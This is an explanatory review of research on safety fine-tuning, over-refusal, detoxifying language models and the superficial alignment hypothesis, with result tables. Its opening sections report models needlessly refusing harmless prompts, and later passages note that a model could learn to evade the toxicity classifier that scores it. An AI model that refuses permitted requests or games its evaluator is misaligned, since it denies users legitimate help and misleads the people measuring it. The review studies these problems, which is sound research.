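Kim and Kim traced much of the problem to stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." They took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, added 1,024 Alpaca examples and trained four newer base models on different versions of the safety responses. One version had a stock refusal followed by an explanation, another had only the explanation, and a third had an explanation that named the harmful act. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered, followed by the percentage of requests it answered from a harmful set called MaliciousInstruct:

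| Base model | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only | Explanation naming the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 / 2 | 71 / 6 | 80 / 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49 / 0 | 75 / 6 | 83 / 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44 / 3 | 68 / 3 | 72 / 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 / 2 | 65 / 3 | 72 / 6 |

Removing the stock refusal led all four models to answer many more harmless prompts, and naming the act helped further. On this test, the models trained on the third version also answered harmful requests slightly more often. Kim and Kim consider the three versions about equally safe, and the differences were smaller when GPT-5.1 judged the responses. The result revises Bianchi and colleagues' finding by showing that needless refusals depend on how the safety responses are written as well as how many there are.

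In a follow-up experiment, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation. Llama then answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, down from 71%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. A likely reason is that the phrase appeared only before explanations of why something was harmful. The model could learn to open with it whenever a prompt contained a risky word such as "shoot", and continue with a warning. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 55%, which also suggests that repetition is part of the problem.

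### Choosing the mixture

Mixing more general data into safety training can also reduce needless refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varied the share of general data in the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Raising it from 10% to 50% cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.4% to 5.9%. At 60% the rate rose to 11.8%, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 34 prompts, so the increase would be just two prompts. The model also became less safe once the general share reached 40%.

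*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found a similar trade-off with 4,000 safety examples and between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. As the number of general examples rose, the models kept more of their other abilities but gained less safety. In *DataRx* (2026), better safety generally came with more needless refusals. The choice of safety data also mattered. A few examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced the success rate of attacks on the models, but adding more sometimes raised it.

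Harmless prompts that look dangerous may be more useful than general data because they teach the model to distinguish them from harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data had too few such prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a good balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals after training on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to reduce such refusals.

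*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the trade-off by adding one harmless prompt that resembled an attack to the training data for every harmful prompt. This reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain harmless requests from 32%–36% to 14%–17%, depending on how the harmful prompts were chosen. Refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks fell from 74%–84% but were still 30%–51%. The success rate of actual attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one selection method and from 3.1% to 7.9% with the other.

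## Does continued pre-training on chosen text lower toxicity too?

Further training on documents chosen for their low toxicity makes a base model moderately less toxic, even when the prompt doesn't ask for respectful language, which InstructGPT's training did not achieve. But this method isn't designed to teach a model to follow instructions, and it worked less well on very large models. Developers can reduce toxicity more by labelling toxic text during pre-training, though much of the benefit depends on putting the right label in front of the prompt.

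### Training on the least toxic documents

Gehman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. They used Perspective to score documents from an open copy of GPT-2's training data for toxicity, then continued the model's pre-training on a non-toxic selection, a method they call domain-adaptive pre-training.

For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-2 on toxic documents. For a third copy, they put a tag before each document that marked it as toxic or non-toxic, and then put the non-toxic tag before every test prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt:

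| Further training | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% | 33% |
| Non-toxic documents | 59% | 23% | 9% |
| Toxic documents | 96% | 77% | 93% |
| Tagged documents | 84% | 44% | 26% |

Training on toxic documents had the opposite effect, so the choice of documents clearly mattered. The improvement on toxic prompts is larger than it looks. If all prompts of one kind were equally likely to lead to toxic continuations, the share of toxic continuations fell by a little under 60% for both kinds.

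Gehman and colleagues didn't test whether the model followed instructions better, and there is little reason to think it did. The training documents were ordinary web pages, so the less toxic GPT-2 would probably still respond to a question with more questions.

### Text the model writes itself

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, replaced the web documents with text from the model itself. Their best version works as follows:

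1. The model writes documents without a prompt.
2. The researchers pick the least toxic documents and use their first halves as prompts.
3. The model writes new continuations of these prompts.
4. Perspective scores the results, and the researchers keep the less toxic half, about 50,000 documents.
5. The model trains on these documents with the ordinary pre-training loss.

The researchers compared this with training on 150,000 non-toxic web documents, using five models that shared the same pre-training data. They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average pre-training loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Accuracy is the average over nine language tasks. Each cell below gives the result before further training, after training on web documents, and after training on the model's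 own text:

| Parameters | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% / 37% / 30% | 17.8 / 18.0 / 19.6 | 46.7% / 46.0% / 46.3% |
| 357 million | 58% / 43% / 36% | 13.2 / 13.3 / 14.4 | 50.0% / 49.9% / 49.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% / 43% / 37% | 10.2 / 10.4 / 11.2 | 54.3% / 54.7% / 54.4% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% / 45% / 38% | 7.9 / 8.1 / 8.9 | 60.0% / 59.1% / 59.1% |
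| 530 billion | 59% / 49% / 43% | 6.3 / 7.3 / 7.9 | 64.6% / 63.4% / 62.6% |

Training on the model's own text lowered toxicity more at every model size, with a third as many documents, but it also raised perplexity more. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training works well because the model's own text covers the kinds of text it is most likely to produce.

Text from one model can also detoxify others. In *UniDetox* (2025), training on detoxifying text derived from GPT-2 XL made three larger models from other developers less toxic. Text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL also reduced toxicity somewhat, so part of the benefit may not depend on careful selection. But when Wang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic, its toxicity probability rose from 59% to 61%. They suspect this is because the comments were still more toxic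 on average than the model's own filtered text.

Wang and colleagues report that their method reduced toxic outputs by 27% for the largest model, compared with 25% for InstructGPT. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on how many prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and the second applies when the model is told to be respectful.

### Why size mattered

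Before the extra training, all five models were about equally toxic, which suggests that toxicity comes mainly from the training data. Afterwards, the larger models were more toxic than the smaller ones. Assuming all prompts were equally risky, training each model on text it had generated cut the share of toxic continuations by 57% for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. The largest model's general performance also suffered more, with perplexity rising 25% and accuracy falling two points.

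Wang and colleagues tried three ways to improve the result for the 530-billion-parameter model:

| Change | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 7.9 | 62.6% |
| Twice as much text | 41% | 7.9 | 62.0% |
| Five passes through the text instead of three | 39% | 9.6 | 58.8% |
| Training only small added layers | 41% | 7.2 | 63.3% |

The extra passes lowered toxicity most but badly damaged the model, probably through overfitting. Training only small added layers, called adapters, and leaving the original parameters unchanged gave the best compromise. Even so, about two in five prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

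The researchers used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the results, so a model could have scored better by learning to avoid whatever Perspective flags, without becoming less toxic. To check this, they had 187 people rate continuations from 19 models. The models' average human and Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97, so the improvement was probably real.

### Filtering before pre-training

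Developers can also remove toxic documents before pre-training starts. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web text, after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective. The strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 17% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 41% on toxic ones.

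The strict filter also made the model much worse at predicting text. Its loss was close to that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A milder filter that kept 85% of the documents still lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 28%.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

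A model can learn from toxic text without imitating it if the training data marks which text is toxic. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tested two kinds of label. They split their pre-training data into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. One kind of label, MEDA, adds "toxicity: 0.1" to the start of some samples that score below 0.1, and "toxicity: 0.5" to most that score 0.5 or more. The other, INST, uses plain English, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:".

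With INST, the researchers labelled 90% of the samples that scored above the upper toxicity threshold and 90% of those that scored below the lower one. Most samples scored between the two thresholds, so about 65% of the data had no label. The researchers put the non-toxic label before the prompt when generating text.

Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST reduced the toxicity probability by an average of 61%, MEDA by 54%, and replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones by only 17%. Neither kind of label noticeably hurt accuracy on five standard language tasks. In an 8.3-billion-parameter model, INST reduced the toxicity probability by 69.5%.

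Most of this improvement depends on the label in the prompt. Without the label, INST's reduction was only about 7%, 54 percentage points smaller than with it. InstructGPT's improvement also depends on the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can put the toxic label in the prompt can use it to get toxic text.

### One tagged document

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled individual sentences. They gave every sentence a "good" or "bad" tag depending on its score from Detoxify. Here is how this might work for a short, made-up document:

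| Tag before the sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Good | The council approved a new bridge on Tuesday. |
| Bad | Everyone who voted for it is a worthless idiot. |
| Good | Construction will start in May. |

Each tag is a single new token. If $c^i$ is the tag for sentence $x^i$, training maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. This is the ordinary pre-training objective applied to the tagged document. The model still learns to predict the insult, but it learns that insults follow the "bad" tag.

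To generate text, a program gives the model the "good" tag to continue from. Since the model has also learned to predict tags, it could produce a "bad" tag after the first sentence and then write an insult. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes a simple solution, which is to set the probability of both tags to zero during generation.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Without a prompt, the ordinary model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for the model whose training text was tagged for toxicity. The tagged model also did slightly better on LAMBADA. The Detoxify classifier provided both the tags and the final scores, so part of the thirteenfold reduction may come from the model learning to produce toxic text that Detoxify misses.

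The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, using the most successful prompts from each round as examples for the next. After ten rounds, the tagged model's toxicity score was still far lower than the ordinary model's, but it was rising with no sign of levelling off.

### Acting during pre-training or afterwards

Korbak and colleagues tested whether it helps to start early by training models without tags for either half or 90% of the tokens and with tags for the rest. Both models were clearly more toxic than the one trained with tags throughout, and the model with the shortest tagged stage was the most toxic. Even that stage used a tenth of the training tokens, far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning.

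The models that started later also saw fewer tagged sentences, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. To do that, researchers would have to give early-starting and late-starting models the same number of tagged tokens.

Gehman and colleagues added tags after pre-training, and the tags barely reduced toxicity. Adding them this late may be part of the reason, but the training run was also short, and they tagged whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked much better on individual sentences.

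Prabhumoye and colleagues compared INST with Wang and colleagues' method, which trains a model on its own text, using models with 357 million parameters. INST reduced the toxicity probability by 60%, compared with 38% for Wang and colleagues' method, and raised perplexity by less than 1%, compared with 9%. Each reduction is relative to that study's own base model, and only INST benefited from a label in the prompt.

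Further training of an existing model still often takes less compute than labelling text during pre-training. Labelling requires scoring the whole dataset and training a model from scratch, while a developer who already has a base model can train it on 50,000 documents.

### Why some toxic text may help

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model needs to be trained on toxic text to become good at avoiding it. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including a respectful prompt, instruction tuning, DPO and steering. Steering shifts some of the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model generates text.

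Each cell gives the toxicity score on ToxiGen and then on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Respectful prompt | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |

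Training on 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained on clean text. The difference was large for DPO and small for instruction tuning.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to suppress toxicity without affecting those concepts too. In line with this, a simple classifier detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of a model trained without it.

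These models are small, and the researchers trained only two for each proportion of 4chan text. Steering helped less when the proportion rose above 10%, but the best proportion could be quite different for a larger model. A developer who doesn't plan to treat the model afterwards would do better to leave the 4chan text out.

Li and colleagues also tested INST, which cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. The large reductions that Prabhumoye and colleagues found on RealToxicityPrompts may therefore depend on the model and data.

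### Rewriting harmful documents

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful documents, keeping much of the information but changing how it was presented. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational texts about why such requests are wrong. The dialogues amount to prompts with good responses, so pre-training on them resembles instruction tuning.

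The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They then gave all the models the same instruction tuning (which included safety examples) and some training on school mathematics. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, which isn't the same as toxicity.

With ordinary web data, the model complied 38.8% of the time. Training only on the safest documents raised this rate to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten documents lowered it to 33.6%, then adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the educational texts lowered it to 20.0%. Also inserting a warning tag throughout harmful documents brought the rate down to about 8%. During generation, a program took several possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the tag, according to the model's predictions.

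When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. They take this as evidence for intervening early in training. But the model with the 8% rate seems to have been trained on the rewritten data as well. If so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tag's timing.

The best time to start can depend on how text is sampled from the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same methods after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, and trained only on safe documents before that point. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest with a start at 20% or 60%, and least safe when trained only on safe documents throughout. Starting at 0% worked best when the program used the warning tag to discard risky continuations, perhaps because the model had more time to learn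 what the tag meant.

Models that started training on the rewritten data earlier also saw more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be separated here either. But quantity alone can't explain why models that started at intermediate points did best with ordinary sampling.

These results seem to conflict with those of Welbl and colleagues, who found that filtering made a model less toxic. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. A model that has rarely seen abuse is less likely to produce it spontaneously, but it may also have learned less about which requests to refuse.

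Pre-training documents can also describe how an AI system should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, which measures how badly they behave as AI systems, from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The result suggests that pre-training text can affect more than a model's tone, but it doesn't show that such documents reduce toxicity.

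### The cost to minority-group language

Choosing text by its toxicity score can make a model worse at handling harmless text by or about minority groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including continued pre-training on non-toxic comments. Perplexity on non-toxic tweets rose disproportionately for those that were in African-American English or mentioned minority identities. One method, which steers the model during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

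When the prompt was in African-American English, human raters also found the treated models' continuations worse and more likely to change the subject. So for users who write in this dialect, the treated models were less toxic but worse at doing what they wanted.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minority groups they target. A filter based on such labels removes harmless text along with the abuse.

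Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern after filtering C4. Without filtering, their model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups they tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. African-American English made up only 0.07% of C4's documents before filtering, and filtering worsened predictions for it more than for White-aligned English.

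Filtering still reduced toxicity for prompts in both dialects. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human ratings of toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. These averages come from only 100 samples for each model and dialect, so the difference between the dialects means little.

The side effect also makes progress harder to measure. Among the continuations from the most strongly filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless, so further reductions in the score could come from models mentioning certain groups less often rather than from less abuse.

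In Wang and colleagues' study, the damage was more even across groups. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own text raised perplexity by about 10% on text about Hispanic Americans and 9% on text about European Americans. Perplexity also rose about equally on text about male and female actors. They didn't test dialects, where Xu and colleagues found some of the clearest harm.

Labels keep minority-group text in the training data, but the model may still learn to avoid minority dialects. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless post in African-American English as toxic, INST can label it as toxic, and the non-toxic label in a prompt would then steer the model away from that dialect. Xu and colleagues expected such methods to have the same bias. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias could affect their results, but they didn't measure how well their models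 handled different dialects.

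## Why can a small set of examples teach a model to follow instructions in general?

Instruction tuning uses very little data compared with pre-training, and its examples cover only a few of the things people ask for. Yet tuned models respond sensibly to requests unlike any of those examples. The most popular explanation is that the base model could already respond this way and tuning only makes it do so by default. Experiments support this for ordinary requests, since models can learn to answer them from training that contains no instructions. The explanation is weaker for mathematics and for prompts with precise constraints, where more data keeps improving the responses.

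### A thousand examples

This explanation is usually called the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough.

The researchers trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training. They took 600 examples from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit writing forum and 50 from a collection of academic tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

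Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as better or equally good in 65% of comparisons with Davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so LIMA's win rates were lower. The comparison didn't include the untuned LLaMA, so it doesn't measure how much the 1,000 examples improved the model.

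Small additions to LIMA's training data had large effects. The original data contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46. Adding six examples with formatting requirements also greatly improved its responses to prompts that specified a structure, such as a marketing plan with five named parts.

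Zhou and colleagues argue that such rapid learning means the model already had the ability. That is plausible, but the first 1,000 examples hadn't brought it out reliably, so a small dataset still has to include the right kinds of examples.

### Training on responses without instructions

If the base model can already match responses to instructions, it shouldn't need training on the two together. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* by deleting the instructions from LIMA's training data. Their method, response tuning, raises the probability of each response after an empty prompt.

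They also tried training on a single narrow task and replacing training with a few hand-written rules. To measure the results, they used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length. The opponent was always the same base model tuned on LIMA's full instruction-response pairs, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality:

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
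| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | Not tested |

Models trained only on responses came close to models trained on pairs of instructions and responses. About a tenth of LIMA's responses revealed the instruction by restating the question at the start, which might have helped, but rewriting those responses left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged at 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template could also have helped. Llama's win rate was 41.8% when meaningless labels replaced them.

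In a separate test, Hewitt and colleagues gave a model an instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to two good responses, one written for that instruction and one written for a different instruction. If the instruction had no effect on the probabilities, the matching response would be more probable half the time. It was more probable 80.4% of the time with the untuned Llama-2-7B and 77.4% of the time with the tuned version.

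The base model already links instructions to suitable responses, at least roughly. It can still fail to answer, because suitable and unsuitable responses may both be very unlikely compared with, say, another question. Response tuning, which trains on responses without their instructions, makes helpful answers in general more likely, and the existing link then favours the right one.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with four newer base models and had people judge the results. Three students rated responses to 805 instructions. Each cell gives the percentage they found acceptable after ordinary instruction tuning and then after training on responses only:

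| Base model | Untuned | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 99 / 97 | 96 / 87 | 93 / 87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 98 / 96 | 98 / 84 | 95 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 99 / 95 | 96 / 89 | 96 / 96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 92 / 87 | 93 / 81 | 86 / 83 |

The Alpaca column uses a version of the dataset with responses by GPT-4. The untuned models' scores are so low partly because they received the instruction with no examples of what an answer should look like. An and colleagues gave base models, with no further training, a prompt containing three sample responses, one sample refusal and some general guidance, but no sample instructions. GPT-4 rated the models' answers about as highly as when the prompt also included the sample instructions.

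The training text doesn't have to consist of answers. An and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. The model then responded appropriately to varied instructions.

Seeing the instructions during training still helped the model follow details. On InFoBench, which splits each prompt into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after ordinary tuning on Alpaca, 69% after training on the responses alone, and 36% without tuning. When one prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons, the model trained on responses alone put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

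### Refusing requests the model never saw in training

An and colleagues used the same approach to test whether a model can learn what to refuse from refusals alone. They took up to 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' safety data, removed the harmful requests, and mixed the refusals with 1,000 ordinary responses. The table gives the average refusal rate on four sets of harmful requests when the ordinary responses came from Alpaca:

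| Base model | Responses only, no refusals | Responses only, 500 refusals | Full pairs, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 45% | 90% |

Training on responses alone made every model refuse more often, but only Gemma-2-9B refused almost as often as its counterpart trained on full pairs. The results also depend on the other responses in the mixture. With LIMA's responses instead of Alpaca's, Llama-3.1-8B refused 85% of harmful requests after training on responses alone and 77% after training on full pairs.

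This is probably possible because many of the refusals include a description of what is being refused, such as help with a crime or with hurting animals, so a model can match them to requests on the same subject. For most of these models, though, including the harmful requests in training helped with refusals much more than including ordinary instructions helped with ordinary answers.

### Why a model trained on poems can answer other questions

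Response tuning still shows the model what good general answers look like, while Hewitt and colleagues' narrow datasets do not. The poetry data, for instance, contains only requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. One might expect a model trained on it to answer everything in verse.

The models mostly wrote ordinary answers to ordinary questions, with some traces of their training. When the researchers asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes listed the states with hyphens, the way a recipe lists ingredients. The model trained on mathematics often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, which marked the solution in its training data. It used the full style of that data mainly for prompts that resembled mathematics problems.

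The model trained on chess games was the exception. It responded to almost every prompt with chess moves, perhaps because games begin in so few ways that it learned to start every response with the same moves.

These narrow models were much worse than properly tuned ones, losing about 70% to 90% of comparisons even excluding chess. But the poetry model's win rate of 22.9% is nearly ten times the base model's, and none of that improvement can come from examples of general answers. Narrow training presumably teaches the model to respond to the prompt instead of continuing it. That change is useful for nearly any request, which would explain the broad gains.

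### Three rules that replace training

To test how simple the change can be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a tiny language model by hand. It has three rules, which add to or subtract from the score of each possible next token:

| Rule | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| End the response | The token that ends the response gains 0.06 points for every token written so far |
| Adjust 15 tokens | Eight tokens lose 3 to 6 points, and seven gain 1 point |
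| Avoid repetition | Every token already used in the response loses 1.5 points |

The eight penalised tokens include the left angle bracket, which begins the markers in the chat template, and "I", "We" and "should", which the base model tended to use in needless refusals. They also include "What", a natural way to begin another question. The seven favoured tokens are the exclamation mark, the line break and some formatting symbols.

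The rules can't write a sensible sentence alone, so a program combines them with the base model. For each new token, it does the following:

1. The base model assigns a probability to every possible token.
2. The program adds up each token's scores from the three rules. Most tokens start with a score of zero.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
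4. It multiplies each token's two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks the most likely token.

In symbols, the combined probability of token $w$ after text $x$ is

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over all tokens. Multiplying means that a token needs a reasonable probability from both models, so either one can effectively veto it.

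Suppose the prompt asks how US states got their names, and only three tokens could begin the response. The base probabilities here are made up, but the scores are Hewitt and colleagues':

| Token | Base model | Score | Rules | Product | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| < | 0.60 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.0107 | 0.07 |
| I | 0.25 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |
| The | 0.15 | 0 | 0.976 | 0.1463 | 0.92 |

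The products add up to 0.1587, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. "The" gets no bonus but goes from least likely to most likely because the other options lose nearly all of their probability. The base model then continues from "The" and supplies the facts about state names.

The rule for ending responses starts weak and becomes very strong. After 100 tokens, it has added 6 points to the end token's score, which multiplies the token's odds by about 400. If the base model gave the end token a probability of 0.1%, this rule alone would raise it to about 29%.

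The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons with the tuned Llama-2-7B. The rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for ending responses, 14.3% without the repetition penalty and 16.3% without the 15 adjusted tokens. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the connection between question and answer must come from the base model.

The experiment has limits. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand using 56 practice instructions, and the angle-bracket penalty fixes a problem with their chat template. The answers were also often mediocre. When asked about state names, for example, the combined model wrote about the country's size and its first European settlers. Still, the rules show that much of the gap between a base model that ignores a question and one that attempts an answer can come from a few simple habits.

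### Where the base model gets this ability

The hypothesis doesn't explain how pre-training teaches a model to link instructions with responses. An and colleagues suggest that models learn this link from question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange, which are common in pre-training data. That seems likely, but neither study tested it by training a new base model without such pages.

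Some developers deliberately include instruction data in pre-training. For those models, the hypothesis would be true in a less interesting way, because the base model would already have had some instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo, whose developers hadn't intentionally added such data. It gave similar results to Llama-2, so adding instruction data deliberately doesn't seem to be necessary.

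### Mathematics and new facts

The strongest challenge to the hypothesis comes from tasks with a correct answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The copy trained on LIMA's examples solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems, while the copy trained on GSM8K solved 46.5%.

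However, when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24%. It apparently favored the chattier style even when the answer was wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about Hewitt and colleagues' win rates, which also come from a model judge. An and colleagues' human ratings are less open to this objection, although people can also miss errors in a fluent answer.

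Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the errors of models trained on different amounts of mathematics data. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and the full 7,500. Across several tasks, accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task.

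Training can raise a model's scores without giving it a new ability. An and colleagues gave the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, without any tuning, eight worked examples in the prompt. It solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems, more than Llama-3-8B did after training on 1,000 of them. The models and test conditions differ, but a good part of the improvement from training may have been ability that a better prompt could also bring out.

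New facts are a clearer case, since a base model can't know about events after its training data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 such events and asked questions that needed an extra step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. When the prompt included the relevant event, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a copy trained to answer in steps, using only older facts, answered 71%. Tuning improved how the model used information that pre-training hadn't supplied.

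### Measuring how much tuning adds

Part of the disagreement comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

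Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model $\theta$. The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or new parameters it contains, in compressed form, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is then that access to a pre-trained model makes many difficult tasks solvable with a short program.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such programs, the three base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. This is good evidence that the models already had most of the mathematical ability.

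The best scores needed much more information. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, which tests verifiable constraints such as word limits. For the smaller SmolLM3, the GSM8K score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its parameters. A program that long could contain an entire new model, so the change is hard to call superficial.

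After the developers' own post-training, lengthening a program beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the models. But post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. If post-training only made existing ability easier to reach, these scores should have changed less. The developers had included training data for both tests, which may explain part of the increase.

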